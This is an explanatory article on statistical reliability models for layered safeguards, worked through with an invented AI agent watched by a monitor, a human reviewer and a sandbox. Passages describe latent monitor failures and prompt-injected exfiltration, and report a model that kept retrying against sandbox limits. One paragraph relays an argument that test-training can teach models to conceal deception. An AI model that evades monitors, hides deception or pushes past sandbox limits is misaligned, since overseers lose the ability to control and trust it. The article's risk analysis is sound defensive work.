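# Reliability models for layered safeguards: counting partial failures before a serious incident

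## Layers, partial failures and the hazard rate

Reliability engineering is the study of how often equipment fails, how long it lasts and what happens when it breaks. Manufacturers have used it since just after the Second World War, and nuclear regulators, space programmes and defence agencies have adopted its methods for estimating risk. One long-standing problem is how to estimate the risk of an accident that several safeguards are meant to prevent. A refinery furnace, for example, may have an alarm, an automatic fuel shut-off valve and an operator on shift, any one of which can prevent a fire. Fires are therefore rare, so engineers have little direct evidence of how likely the next one is. Individual safeguards fail more often, and engineers can use records of these partial failures in statistical models to estimate the risk of a serious accident, provided that the models' assumptions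 fit the safeguards. Companies that build AI systems now layer safeguards in a similar way and face the same problem.

### An agent with three safeguards

Suppose a company lets an AI agent work on its software. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, here by issuing commands on a computer. This example and its numbers are invented. The company is worried that the agent will send customer records to an outside server, so it uses three safeguards. An automated monitor checks the agent's actions and halts the session if something looks wrong. A human reviewer reads the agent's proposed commands and can reject any of them. A sandbox, which is a closed-off computing environment, blocks connections to outside addresses.

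Each of the three is a *layer*, one of several safeguards meant to stop the same harm. A *demand* is an occasion on which the company needs its layers, in this case a command that would send the records out. The command counts as a demand whether the agent misread its instructions or obeyed text that an outsider had planted on a web page. If the monitor and the reviewer both let the command through and the sandbox blocks it, two layers have failed and one has held. This is a *partial failure*, the failure of one or more layers while at least one other holds. The command is also a *near miss*, a demand that gets past at least one layer but does no serious harm, either because another layer stops it or by luck. It would be luck if all three layers failed but the receiving server happened to be offline. The *serious incident* is the outcome that the layers exist to prevent, which in this case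 happens when every layer fails and the records leave the company.

Partial failures and near misses overlap, but a partial failure can occur without a near miss. Suppose an engineer opens the sandbox's network access on Monday to install software and forgets to close it. The sandbox has failed from Monday on, but there is no near miss until the agent tries to send something out. If the engineer closes the access on Wednesday and the agent has tried nothing, no near miss occurs, and a log of near misses would omit the failure.

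Versions of all three layers are already in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an agent's entire session, can pause it, and alerts the user, who decides whether the work continues. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on developers' own machines. InfoQ (2026) reports that it first relied on a person to approve each file write, shell command and network access. Anthropic later added a sandbox that lets the agent write inside its workspace and denies it network access by default. In another mode, a model called a classifier replaces the human check and sorts each action as acceptable or unacceptable.

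### Evident and latent failures

How long a layer stays failed depends a good deal on whether anybody notices. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay, distinguishes evident failures from latent ones, which it calls "hidden", using examples from its author's former work at ExxonMobil. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay as the author's own view. An evident failure shows itself in normal operation. A driver soon notices a flat tyre, and refinery staff soon notice a large leak or a pump or compressor that has shut down. A latent failure goes unnoticed in normal operation. The spare tyre can sit flat in the boot for a year, and a rarely used valve can stick open without causing a problem until somebody urgently needs it closed. The essay's worst case is a valve that fails to stop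 the flow of fuel to a malfunctioning furnace, which turns an expensive shutdown into a deadly fire.

Safeguards are especially prone to latent failure, because much safety equipment does nothing visible until an emergency. In the running example, a monitor has a latent failure if it keeps running after an agent upgrade but no longer recognises some kinds of transfer. Its log will look as clean as before. A monitor crash that ends the session is an evident failure, which has the advantage that operators can see what to fix.

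Human layers are harder to classify. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of the requests put to them, which, according to InfoQ, reduced the practical value of continuous review. This does not prove that anyone approved something harmful, since most of the requests may well have been harmless. An attentive reviewer and one who clicks "yes" from habit could both approve requests at this rate. The company therefore cannot tell from the approval rate alone whether this layer still works, and nothing alerts it if the layer stops working.

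The essay raises a concern with no counterpart in refineries. Developers sometimes run honeypot tests, which put a model in a simulated situation where it might gain from deceiving its trainers. If the model tries to deceive them, the failure is evident and the developers learn from it. Training the model to pass such tests can then reward better concealment as well as better behaviour, which can turn an evident failure into a latent one. The essay bases this argument on training incentives and does not measure how often it happens. The argument is still a reason to treat a passed test as weaker evidence when developers have trained the model on tests of that kind.

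### Waiting times and the hazard rate

The simplest statistical description of events that arrive unpredictably is the *Poisson process*. Its assumptions are that events come one at a time, independently of each other, and at a constant average rate, usually written λ (lambda). In a period of length t the expected number of events is λt, and the chance of exactly n events is

P(N = n) = (λt)ⁿ e^(−λt) / n!

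where e is about 2.718 and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n (with 0! equal to 1). Let the agent in the example produce two demands a month on average. The chance of a month with no demand at all is then e^(−2), or 13.5%, and the chance of a month with four or more is about 14%. A quiet month and a bad month are roughly equally common, and neither is a sign that anything has changed.

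The waiting time follows from the same formula. Call the time to the next event T. T exceeds t exactly when no event arrives within t, so setting n = 0 gives

S(t) = P(T > t) = e^(−λt)

S(t) is the *survival function*, the probability that the event has not happened by time t, and a waiting time with this survival function has an *exponential distribution*. Lecture notes from Auburn University derive the same link between Poisson counts and exponential waits for the failure of a component. The mean wait is 1/λ, but the median is only about 0.693/λ, so more than half of all waits are shorter than the mean. *Exponential*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example with a failure rate of 0.01 per hour, where the mean time to failure is 100 hours and the chance of failure by hour 100 is 63%.

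The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. In symbols,

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

where f(t) is the probability density, the chance per unit of time that the event falls at t as seen from the very start. For the exponential distribution f(t) = λe^(−λt), the two exponential terms cancel, and h(t) = λ at every t.

To illustrate the difference between f and h with invented numbers, suppose that serious incidents have a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per year. At the start, the chance that the first incident will happen in the eleventh year is 3.5%, mostly because it will probably have happened sooner. For a company that has gone ten years without an incident, the chance of one in the eleventh year is 9.5%, the same as it was in the first.

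This is what engineers mean when they say that such a system has no memory. The chance of lasting a further time t, after lasting s already, is

P(T > s + t | T > s) = e^(−λ(s + t)) / e^(−λs) = e^(−λt)

and s has dropped out. Time already survived neither uses the system up nor makes it safer. An incident is never "overdue", and a long quiet run earns no credit. NIST notes that the exponential is the only distribution with a constant failure rate, so among waiting-time distributions a constant hazard and a lack of memory come to the same thing. The people who run the system do have a memory, of course. If they do not know λ, ten quiet years are a reason to think it low, but what has changed is their estimate and not the hazard.

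The assumption of a constant failure rate is often false over a whole lifetime. Engineers draw the failure rate of many products as a "bathtub curve", which starts high while defects from design and manufacture emerge, stays low and flat for a long time, and rises as parts wear out. The exponential distribution fits the flat stretch. *Ensuring AI’s trustworthiness*, a guest article on the OECD's AI policy site, applies the curve to AI systems, with design and training flaws at the start, unexpected inputs in the middle, and declining performance at the end as the world moves away from the training data. The analogy is loose because software has no parts to wear out, and the article predicts a series of partly overlapping bathtub curves.

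This seems the better model for an agent that its developer keeps replacing. OpenAI says that its earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox, while a newer internal model, trained for long tasks, often kept trying. A change like that can suddenly raise the rate of demands. It also makes the assumption of independence less plausible, because an agent that retries after each refusal produces demands in bursts. An analyst can handle the bursts by counting each one as a single demand. For the changing rate, NIST describes a standard approximation that divides the period into intervals and gives each its own constant rate. With AI systems, it is natural to start a new interval whenever the model or a safeguard changes.

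### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

Engineers call the practice of stacking layers *defence in depth*, a term from military strategy. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, define it as having several protections against a safety failure, so that safety can survive the loss of some of them. To show its appeal, they compare a single technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The ten together leave a risk of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if their failures are independent, and a risk of 0.1 if they always fail together.

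The best-known image of the idea comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compares defensive layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Ideally every layer would be intact, but real ones have many holes, which keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through all of them. His layers include engineered devices such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as pilots and control-room operators, and procedures. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reports that the image took about ten years to reach its familiar form, and also reviews its critics.

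Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips, mistakes and violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually short-lived. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators breached plant procedures by switching off successive safety systems. Latent conditions, such as understaffing, alarms that nobody trusts or construction faults, result from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and managers, and can lie dormant for years. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues report that Reason used "latent failures" for unsafe conditions higher up in an organisation. Reliability engineers use the term more narrowly for a particular layer that has stopped working without anyone noticing, such as a stuck valve that nobody has tested. Understaffing that everybody knows about is therefore a latent condition in Reason's sense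 but not a latent failure in the engineering sense.

Several AI developers have adopted the idea. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth as a core principle and cites aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles as models. It describes layers of safeguards that would all have to fail for an incident to occur. After trouble with the long-running model mentioned above, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards around defence in depth and monitoring whole sessions. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind also refers to defence in depth when discussing misuse of its models. Anthropic says its safeguards team works "across multiple layers", from usage policy and training to testing and real-time enforcement.

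The companies differ in what they count as a layer. Model training and usage policy mostly make demands rarer, whereas a sandbox stops a demand that has already arisen. Anthropic's automatic mode for Claude Code has "two layers of defense". The first scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. The second checks what the agent is about to do. A warning that works prevents the demand, so only the check on actions is a layer in the strict sense. An analyst who multiplied failure probabilities from a company's list of safeguards would be mixing how often demands arise with how likely a safeguard is to fail when one does.

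### Whether a failed layer stays failed

The Swiss cheese picture has no numbers and doesn't specify how long a hole lasts. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes holes that open and close at random, whereas Reason's latent conditions can create long-lasting ones. The two cases need different mathematics. Long-lasting failures accumulate. If a sandbox that an engineer left open on Monday is still open when the monitor breaks on Tuesday, a company with three layers has only one left. The hazard rate of a serious incident rises with the number of failed layers that nobody has repaired, and under simple assumptions the time until the last layer fails has a gamma distribution.

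A working monitor might miss one harmful command in twenty at random, so that one miss doesn't make another more likely. If the other layers behave in the same way, each demand tests all of them afresh, and a serious incident requires all of them to fail on the same demand. As long as the rate of demands and the chance of a joint failure stay constant, so does the hazard rate. A near miss doesn't change that rate, though it may help the company estimate it. Before using a count of partial failures to estimate the risk of a serious incident, an analyst therefore has to determine whether each layer stays failed once it has failed or whether each demand tests it afresh.

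## The serious incident as the k-th failure

If failed layers stay failed, a serious incident happens once enough failures have added up. The simplest model assumes that failures arrive as a Poisson process at a constant rate λ, that nobody repairs them, and that the k-th failure is the serious incident. The k − 1 failures before it are partial failures.

In the agent example, k is 3 because the monitor, the reviewer and the sandbox must each fail once. After the third failure, the records leave the company the next time the agent tries to send them out. With two demands a month and layers that fail about once a year, the wait for that attempt is short enough to ignore for now.

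The constant rate is the least natural of the three assumptions, because a system that has lost a layer has fewer left that can fail. It holds exactly for a *standby* system of identical units, where each backup stays off, and cannot fail, until the unit before it fails. It may also hold roughly for barriers that an intruder has to break one after another. The standby case is the easiest place to start, but layers that all run at once need an adjustment.

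### Adding up k waits

X₁ is the wait for the first failure, X₂ is the further wait for the second, and so on. In a Poisson process, these waits are independent and each has an exponential distribution with rate λ. The serious incident occurs at time T = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_k.

Take k = 2. If the second failure falls at time t, the first fell at some earlier time u, and the second wait lasted t − u. Adding up over every possible u gives the density

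f₂(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λe^(−λu) · λe^(−λ(t − u)) du = λ²t e^(−λt)

The two exponential terms multiply to e^(−λt) whatever u is, so the integral contributes only a factor of t. Each further wait adds another factor of λ and one more integration of a power of t, and after k waits the density is

f_k(t) = λ(λt)^(k − 1) e^(−λt) / (k − 1)!

This is the gamma distribution with shape k and rate λ, also called the Erlang distribution when k is a whole number. Gorenflo and Mainardi (2018), in *The Mittag-Leffler function in the thinning theory for renewal processes*, derive the same formula with Laplace transforms, which turn a sum of independent waits into a product of transforms. NIST's *Gamma* notes that engineers seldom use the distribution for ordinary failure mechanisms, but it arises naturally for standby systems.

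The survival function needs no integral. The incident has not happened by time t exactly when fewer than k failures have arrived, so it is enough to add the Poisson chances of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k − 1 failures:

S_k(t) = e^(−λt) [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k − 1)/(k − 1)!]

The mean time to the k-th failure is the sum of the k mean waits, k/λ. Because the waits are independent, their variances also add, giving a variance of k/λ² and a standard deviation of √k/λ. The standard deviation divided by the mean is therefore 1/√k, which is 100% for one layer, 58% for three and 10% for a hundred. Incidents that need more failures come later on average, but their timing is more predictable relative to the mean.

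### A hazard rate that starts at zero

Dividing the density by the survival function gives the hazard rate. The exponential terms cancel:

h_k(t) = λ · [(λt)^(k − 1)/(k − 1)!] / [1 + λt + … + (λt)^(k − 1)/(k − 1)!]

The fraction is the probability that exactly k − 1 failures have happened, given that fewer than k have. This is the chance that a system that has had no serious incident has only one layer left, and the hazard is λ times that chance. At the start no layer has failed, so the hazard is zero for k ≥ 2. As time passes, the last term in the denominator outgrows the others, so the fraction approaches 1 and the hazard rises towards λ without reaching it.

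The table shows this for k = 3 and λ = 1 a year, which are invented numbers. At one year the fraction is 0.5/2.5, so the hazard is 0.2 a year. The last column shows a system with the same mean of three years but a constant hazard.

| Time since the start | Chance of the incident by then | Hazard rate (per year) | Chance by then if the hazard were constant at 1/3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% | 0.02 | 8.0% |
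| 1 year | 8.0% | 0.20 | 28.3% |
| 2 years | 32.3% | 0.40 | 48.7% |
| 3 years | 57.7% | 0.53 | 63.2% |
| 5 years | 87.5% | 0.68 | 81.1% |
| 10 years | 99.7% | 0.82 | 96.4% |

The two systems have the same mean time to a serious incident, but the chance of an incident in the first quarter is 0.2% for the layered system and 8.0% for the other. By the fifth year, the layered system is more likely to have had an incident. An operator who knew only the mean would badly overestimate the layered system's early risk and then underestimate the risk of running it without repairs.

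In a NIST standby example with k = 2, a space probe carries a computer with a constant failure rate of 0.033 a month, or a mean life of 30 months. The computer has a 45% chance of surviving a two-year mission. A second computer on standby raises the probe's chance to 81%. With the backup, the probe's hazard is 0.0095 a month at 12 months and 0.015 at 24. This is about 70% lower than with one computer halfway through the mission, but only a little over half lower at the end, because by then the probe is more likely to be running on the backup.

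### Why a quiet start says little

The chance of an incident by time t is the chance of k or more failures. While λt is small, exactly k failures is by far the likeliest way for that to happen, and e^(−λt) is close to 1, so

P(T ≤ t) ≈ (λt)^k / k!

The approximation is always too high because it leaves out the exponential factor. For k = 3 and λ = 1 a year, it gives 0.26% at three months, when the exact probability is 0.22%. At one year it gives 16.7%, more than double the exact 8.0%. The approximation is therefore useful only when λt is well below 1.

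Its main lesson is that doubling the time multiplies the early risk by about 2^k, or eightfold with three layers. In the example, even if a company has had no incident so far, its chance of one rises each quarter, from 0.2% in the first to 1.2% in the second, 2.6% in the third and 4.1% in the fourth.

A clean record also gives little evidence about λ. With k = 3, a company whose layers fail once a year has a 99.8% chance of getting through the first three months without an incident, and one whose layers fail four times a year has a 92.0% chance, so a quiet quarter hardly helps to tell them apart. After a quiet quarter, the chance of an incident in the next nine months is 7.8% for the first company and 74% for the second. A quiet period is proportionate evidence of a low rate under a constant hazard, but under the gamma model nearly every system starts quietly, including those about to fail.

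The exponent also applies to errors in λ. If the true rate is 20% higher than the estimate, the early risk with three layers is about 73% higher. A model can have this kind of error and still predict well. *Conjunction Data Messages behave as a Poisson Process* (Caldas, Soares and colleagues, 2021) models the warnings that satellite operators receive before a close approach. It assumes exponential gaps between warnings, so the time of the n-th warning follows a gamma distribution. On 50,000 test cases, the model's average error in predicting the next warning was 0.15 days, compared with 0.26 days for repeating the last gap. Even so, new warnings arrived slightly more often than predicted in every probability band below the highest. For instance, where the model gave a chance of 80% to 85%, warnings arrived in 90% of cases. The researchers suspect that the true rate is not quite constant.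 This hardly matters when predicting one warning, but it would matter more if the rate had to be raised to the third or fourth power.

Risk also depends on how operating hours are divided into missions. MathPages' *Regulating Risk* considers redundant systems that run in separate missions, each of which fails only if n independent failures occur within it. A mission four times as long is 16 times as likely to fail when n is 2, and 64 times when n is 3. With n = 3, one eight-hour mission therefore carries 16 times the risk of four two-hour missions, even though the total hours are the same. These figures assume that every mission starts with all its units working. A safety case based on the average mission length will also understate the risk, because the long missions contribute so much of it. MathPages puts the understatement at a factor of 1.27 for three failures and a fairly realistic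 mix of lengths, and at about 5 for four failures when most missions are either very short or very long.

### Knowing the count and knowing the time

The gamma hazard applies when an operator knows how long the system has run without an incident but not how many layers have failed. An operator who also knows the count can predict the incident much better. Each wait between failures is exponential and therefore memoryless, so after j failures the remaining time is the sum of k − j fresh waits. This sum has a gamma distribution with shape k − j and does not depend on when the earlier failures happened.

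If the company in the earlier example (k = 3, λ = 1 a year) reaches its first anniversary without an incident, there is a 40% chance that no layer has failed, a 40% chance that one has, and a 20% chance that two have. Without inspecting the layers, the company should estimate a 5.6% chance of an incident in the next three months. If an inspection finds all three layers working, the estimate falls to 0.2%. It is 2.6% if one layer has failed and 22% if two have.

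So the smooth hazard curve is an average over systems in different states. For any one system, the hazard is zero until k − 1 layers have failed, and then it jumps to λ. The company itself doesn't change gradually between its first month and its twelfth, but it may lose a layer without knowing it.

This result assumes that λ is known. When λ has to be estimated, the dates of the failures still matter, because two failures in the first week suggest a higher rate than two failures in two years, even though both leave the same number of layers working. The count must also include latent failures, since a company that counts only the failures it noticed will overestimate how many layers it has left.

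### Stages with unequal rates

Real safeguards fail at different rates. Let the first stage have rate λ₁, the second λ₂ and so on, still in a fixed order. The mean wait is now 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + … + 1/λ_k, and the variance is the sum of the squares of these terms. The hazard again starts at zero but climbs towards the rate of the slowest stage.

Armitage and Doll (1954), in *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*, give a short argument for the early risk. While all the rates are small, the chance that the first k − 1 events have happened by time t, in any order, is about λ₁t × λ₂t × … × λ_(k − 1)t. There are (k − 1)! possible orders, all about equally likely, and only one is the right one. The last event then arrives at rate λ_k, so the density is

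f(t) ≈ λ₁λ₂ … λ_k t^(k − 1) / (k − 1)!

Integrating gives a probability of about λ₁λ₂ … λ_k t^k / k! for a serious incident by time t, when t is small. This is the earlier formula with the product of the rates in place of λ^k. Halving the rate at any stage halves this early risk, so an operator can reduce it by working on whichever layer is cheapest to improve.

The average wait, unlike the early risk, depends mostly on the slowest stage. For example, three stages with invented rates of 0.1, 1 and 10 a year have the same product, 1, as three stages at 1 a year, so the two systems have the same risk in the first days. The chance of an incident within a year is 3.0% for the unequal stages and 8.0% for the equal ones, and the mean waits are 11.1 and 3 years. The early formula becomes inaccurate for the unequal system within weeks, because by then the stage with a rate of 10 has probably happened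 if its turn has come.

*Multistage model of cancer development* (2003) shows mathematically that sufficiently fast stages barely affect the incidence rate. This justifies leaving the wait for the next demand out of the agent example. That wait is a fourth stage with a rate of 24 a year, and including it lowers the chance of an incident in the first year from 8.0% to 7.3%. The same result means that counting layers can overstate protection. A safeguard that fails within days of being exposed adds almost nothing to the time to an incident, so a system with three such layers and one good one behaves as if k were 1.

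### Layers that all run from the start

The monitor, the reviewer and the sandbox all work at once, and any of them can fail first. Engineers call this arrangement *parallel redundancy*. If each of k layers fails independently at rate λ, the first failure arrives at rate kλ, because k layers are exposed to it. The next arrives at rate (k − 1)λ, and the last layer fails at rate λ. This is a chain of unequal stages with a particularly neat answer. The incident has happened by time t if every layer has failed by then, so, as NIST explains, the layers' separate failure probabilities multiply:

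P(T ≤ t) = (1 − e^(−λt))^k

The mean time to the k-th failure is (1/λ)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k), which grows slowly as k increases. The second layer adds half of a single layer's mean life, and the tenth adds a tenth. A standby layer adds a full mean life because it can't fail while it waits.

When λt is small, the probability of an incident by time t is about (λt)^k, which is k! times the standby figure. The factor k! is the number of orders in which the layers can fail, since any order leads to an incident here. With three layers, each failing at a rate of λ = 1 per year, the probability of an incident within a year is 25%, the mean wait is 1.8 years, and the hazard at one year is 0.59 per year.

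These figures look much worse than those of the basic gamma model, but the comparison depends on what λ refers to. Suppose the company's log shows one layer failure a year in total while all three layers are running. Each layer then has a rate of only a third of a failure a year, the chance of an incident in the first year is 2.3%, and the mean wait is 5.5 years. So "one failure a year" can mean a first-year risk of 2.3% if it is the total for three running layers, 8.0% if it is a total that stays constant as layers fail, or 25% if it is the rate for each layer. An analyst should settle which rate is meant before choosing a formula.

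*Expected Time to Failure of a Parallel System* (Reistle and Brehm, 2026) calculates when a parallel system fails on average, given that it fails during a mission. Reistle and Brehm, engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center, wanted to know how long a backup would have to run after the main system failed. Analysts usually assume that the failure comes halfway through the mission. For a 100-hour mission with a 10% chance of failure, Reistle and Brehm calculated average failure times of about 63 hours with two units, 70 with three and 74 with four, and simulations agreed. A single unit fails at about 49 hours on average. The early approximation explains why systems with more units fail later, since a density proportional to t^(k − 1) puts most of the risk near the end.

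The paper's method converts the total chance of failure into a rate for units that fail independently, even though, according to the paper, shared causes probably account for most of that chance. A single event that disables every unit is about as likely early in the mission as late, so including such events would move the average failure time back towards 50 hours. The late failure times are therefore reliable only to the extent that the units fail one by one.

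### When nobody knows k

So far the number of failures needed for an incident has been fixed and known. In practice a company may have three layers on paper and not know whether all three ever worked. Reliability theorists treat this as a *shock model*, in which shocks arrive at random and the number J that a device can take before failing is itself uncertain. The survival function weights the chance of each number of shocks by the chance that the device can survive that many:

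S(t) = Σ P(J > n) · (λt)ⁿ e^(−λt) / n!

with the sum running over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The mean life is the mean gap between shocks times the mean of J, as Bhattacharjee (1996), in *Stochastic comparisons and bounds for aging renewal process shock models*, shows.

The mean wait can hide a large change in early risk. Suppose the company is 90% sure that k is 3 but allows a 10% chance that two of its layers never worked, so that k is 1. With λ = 1 a year, the mean wait drops only from 3 years to 2.8, but the chance of an incident within three months rises from 0.2% to 2.4%. More than nine-tenths of that risk comes from the possibility that k is 1. The hazard now starts at 0.1 a year, the chance that k is 1 multiplied by λ, instead of at zero. Early in the life of a layered system, the risk that some layers never worked can easily exceed the risk calculated on the assumption that they all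 do.

*Shock Models and Wear Processes* (Esary and Marshall, 1973) shows that the hazard keeps rising if each shock is more likely than the one before to be fatal to a device that has survived so far. The invented company doesn't meet this condition. Its first failure has a 10% chance of being the incident, but if the company survives that failure, then k must be 3 and the second failure cannot be the incident. The hazard therefore dips a little in the first weeks before climbing. A partial failure that does no harm uses up a layer, but it also shows that another layer was working.

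If every shock has the same probability p of being fatal, however many came before, the hazard is again constant and the formula reduces to S(t) = e^(−pλt). Mathematicians call this *thinning* because it keeps each event of a Poisson process with probability p and deletes the rest. This applies when each demand tests the layers afresh, so the number of past failures then loses the predictive value it had when layers stayed failed.

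### A test of the model on cancer deaths

The best-known test of this mathematics outside reliability engineering comes from medicine. In the early 1950s, several researchers noticed that death rates from cancer rise with about the sixth power of age. One of them, Nordling, suggested in 1953 that a cancer cell results from seven successive mutations. Under the early approximation, if k rare events must happen in sequence at constant rates, the incidence at age t grows as t^(k − 1), so a sixth power implies k = 7.

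Armitage and Doll tested the idea on cancer deaths in England and Wales in 1950 and 1951. They took 17 series of death rates by sex and cancer site, covering ages 25 to 74 in five-year groups, and plotted the logarithm of the death rate against the logarithm of age. On such a plot, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the power. Nine series, for cancers of the oesophagus, stomach, colon, rectum and pancreas, lay fairly close to straight lines, with slopes from 4.97 to 6.48. Armitage and Doll concluded that these data were consistent with six or seven successive changes in a cell, if the chance of each change stays constant through life.

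The other eight series, which included cancers of the lung, breast, prostate and cervix, did not follow the line. Armitage and Doll argued that for these cancers the rate of some stage had changed over time because of hormones, smoking or exposure at work. They showed that the effect depends on which stage changes. A temporary rise in the rate of the first stage matters most in early life, because the altered cells then have decades to go through the remaining stages. A change in the rate of the last stage affects only the incidence at that moment. If layered safeguards work in the same way, a change that makes the first layer fail more often may not affect the number of serious incidents until long afterwards.

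Some of this explanation had independent support. The shortfall in lung cancer among the old disappeared in comparisons of people born in the same years, as it should if older generations had smoked less. But letting the rates vary also makes the theory much harder to refute, since a suitable history of rates can fit many different curves. The eight irregular series are therefore weaker evidence for the theory than the nine regular ones.

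Armitage and Doll wrote that their findings did not prove a seven-stage process, even for the cancers that fit the pattern. Fewer stages would produce the same curve if the rate of one of them rose with age. For example, two stages give a sixth-power curve if the first has a constant rate and the rate of the second grows as the fifth power of age. The fit also covered only a limited range of ages. Other diseases, such as coronary thrombosis and gastric ulcer, showed similar increases, and it was hard to believe that they all had the same kind of mechanism.

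In 1951 Fisher and Hollomon had proposed a rival explanation, that a tumour needs a colony of six or seven altered cells before it can grow on its own. This predicts the same age curve as seven successive changes in one cell, so the age data could not distinguish the two theories. Experiments on dose counted against the colony theory, which implies that incidence should rise with the fifth or sixth power of a carcinogen's concentration. The experiments suggested that incidence rises roughly in proportion to concentration.

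Three years later, in *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis*, Armitage and Doll (1957) proposed an explanation of the age distribution that used only two stages. *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution* reviews later alternatives, including a two-mutation model from 1979. The number of stages turned out to depend heavily on the modeller's other assumptions.

A company that tried to infer k from its own incidents would have far less data than the 17 cancer series, each of which rested on more than a thousand deaths a year. NIST estimates the shape k as the square of the ratio of the mean failure time to the standard deviation, but this requires a sample of times to the serious incident, which the layers are there to prevent. The slope of a logarithmic plot of the hazard can also mislead, because it equals k − 1 only while λt is small. In the example with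 k = 3 and λ = 1 a year, the slope falls from 2 to 1.2 after one year, and an analyst who read k from it would conclude that about two failures were needed instead of three.

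## How long a partial failure lasts

The gamma model and its variants assume that nobody repairs a failed layer. This is realistic for a space probe or a company that never checks its safeguards. But most operators fix what they find broken, and some partial failures end without repair as soon as the demand has passed. How long failures last can change the expected time to a serious incident by a factor of more than 100. The calculations below still assume that layers fail independently.

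### A race between repair and the next failure

In a system with two layers, the second on standby, whichever layer is in use fails at rate λ. The system is in state 0 when both layers are sound, in state 1 when one has failed and is under repair, and in state 2 when the serious incident has happened. It moves from state 0 to state 1 at rate λ. From state 1 it either moves to state 2 at rate λ or returns to state 0 at the repair rate μ, where 1/μ is the mean repair time. A model like this, in which the next move depends only on the present state, is a *Markov chain*.

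Let m₀ and m₁ be the mean times to the incident from states 0 and 1. The system spends 1/λ in state 0 on average before it reaches state 1, so

m₀ = 1/λ + m₁

State 1 lasts 1/(λ + μ) on average, because either a repair or a second failure can end it. The repair comes first with probability μ/(λ + μ) and puts the system back at the start:

m₁ = 1/(λ + μ) + [μ/(λ + μ)] m₀

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

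m₀ = (2λ + μ)/λ²

Without repair, μ is zero and this is the gamma mean of 2/λ. In an invented example, a company has λ = 1 a year and repairs take a month, so μ is 12 a year. Repair raises the mean time to the incident from 2 years to 14. Each partial failure has a 1 in 13 chance of turning into the incident before the repair is finished, so the company has 13 partial failures on average, about a year apart, including the one that becomes the incident.

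Repair also changes how the hazard rate develops over time. PTC's *Two-component Cold Standby System with Repair*, a page in a software company's manual, describes the same chain and gives the equation s² + (2λ + μ)s + λ² = 0, whose two roots determine how fast the survival probability falls. For the invented company, the roots are about −13.9 and −0.072. The term with the root −13.9 dies away within weeks, leaving a hazard of 0.072 a year. The hazard still starts at zero, but it reaches 69% of its final value after one month and 97% after three. This fits the rule of thumb in Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Markov Methods*, that such systems typically settle down after two or three mean repair times. Without repair, the hazard would be 0.83 a year by the fifth anniversary and still rising.

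Repair makes less difference at the start, because few systems have yet had a failure to repair. The chance of an incident in the first three months is 1.3% with repair and 2.6% without. Repair helps more later, when an unrepaired system would probably be down to its last layer. Since the hazard is nearly constant after the first few months, a quiet period is again evidence of a low rate in proportion to its length.

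If both layers run from the start, the first failure comes twice as fast. *Reliability Calculation of a Parallel Redundant System with Different Failure Rate* (Li, 2016) derives a mean of (3λ + μ)/(2λ²) for this arrangement. The table applies both formulas to layers that each fail once a year, and extends the second formula to three layers, assuming that different layers can be repaired at the same time.

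| Mean repair time | Two layers, one on standby | Two layers, both running | Three layers, all running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never repaired | 2 years | 1.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 3 months | 6 years | 3.5 years | 12 years |
| 1 month | 14 years | 7.5 years | 64 years |
| 1 week | 54 years | 27.5 years | 964 years |
| 1 day | 367 years | 184 years | about 45,000 years |

The last figure is not believable, because something the model leaves out would almost certainly cause an incident first. It means only that three independent failures would hardly ever overlap for a day.

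The table also shows that an extra layer, even an unreliable one, can help far more when somebody repairs it. Campbell, Longsine and Atkins (1993), in *Algorithms for Treating Redundancy in Repairable and Non-Repairable Systems*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, consider two units with mean lives of 50 and 100 hours and repair times of 3 and 5 hours. With prompt repair, the pair fails about every 694 hours. Adding a third unit with a mean life of 25 hours and a two-hour repair time raises this to 4,846 hours. If the operator instead repairs nothing until every unit has failed, a policy Campbell and colleagues call "one of the least effective uses of redundancy", their formulas give 117 hours for the pair and 119 for all three.

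Real repair times seldom follow the exponential distribution used in the chain, but the difference matters little. *Reliability Considerations for a Two Element Redundant System with Generalized Repair Times* compares several distributions of repair time and finds that the gain depends mainly on the failure rate multiplied by the mean repair time.

### Failures that wait for a test

The repair time in these formulas runs from the moment of failure, so it includes any time before somebody notices. In an example from PTC's *Active Redundant Systems*, two units each last 1,000 hours on average and take half an hour to repair. Repair raises the mean life of the pair from 1,500 hours to a million. PTC warns that the calculation assumes an alarm when the first unit fails. Without one, nobody starts the repair, and the million-hour figure is wrong.

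For latent failures, the time between tests matters more than the speed of repair. Suppose a company tests a layer at intervals of τ and fixes any fault at once. The probability that the layer has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is about λt when λt is small. This probability rises in an almost straight line from zero to λτ, so its average is about λτ/2. Engineers call this average the *average unavailability*, the long-run fraction of time the layer cannot do its job.

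If the company tests two such layers at the same moments, both are down with probability (λt)² at time t, and the average over the interval is

(1/τ) ∫₀^τ (λt)² dt = (λτ)²/3

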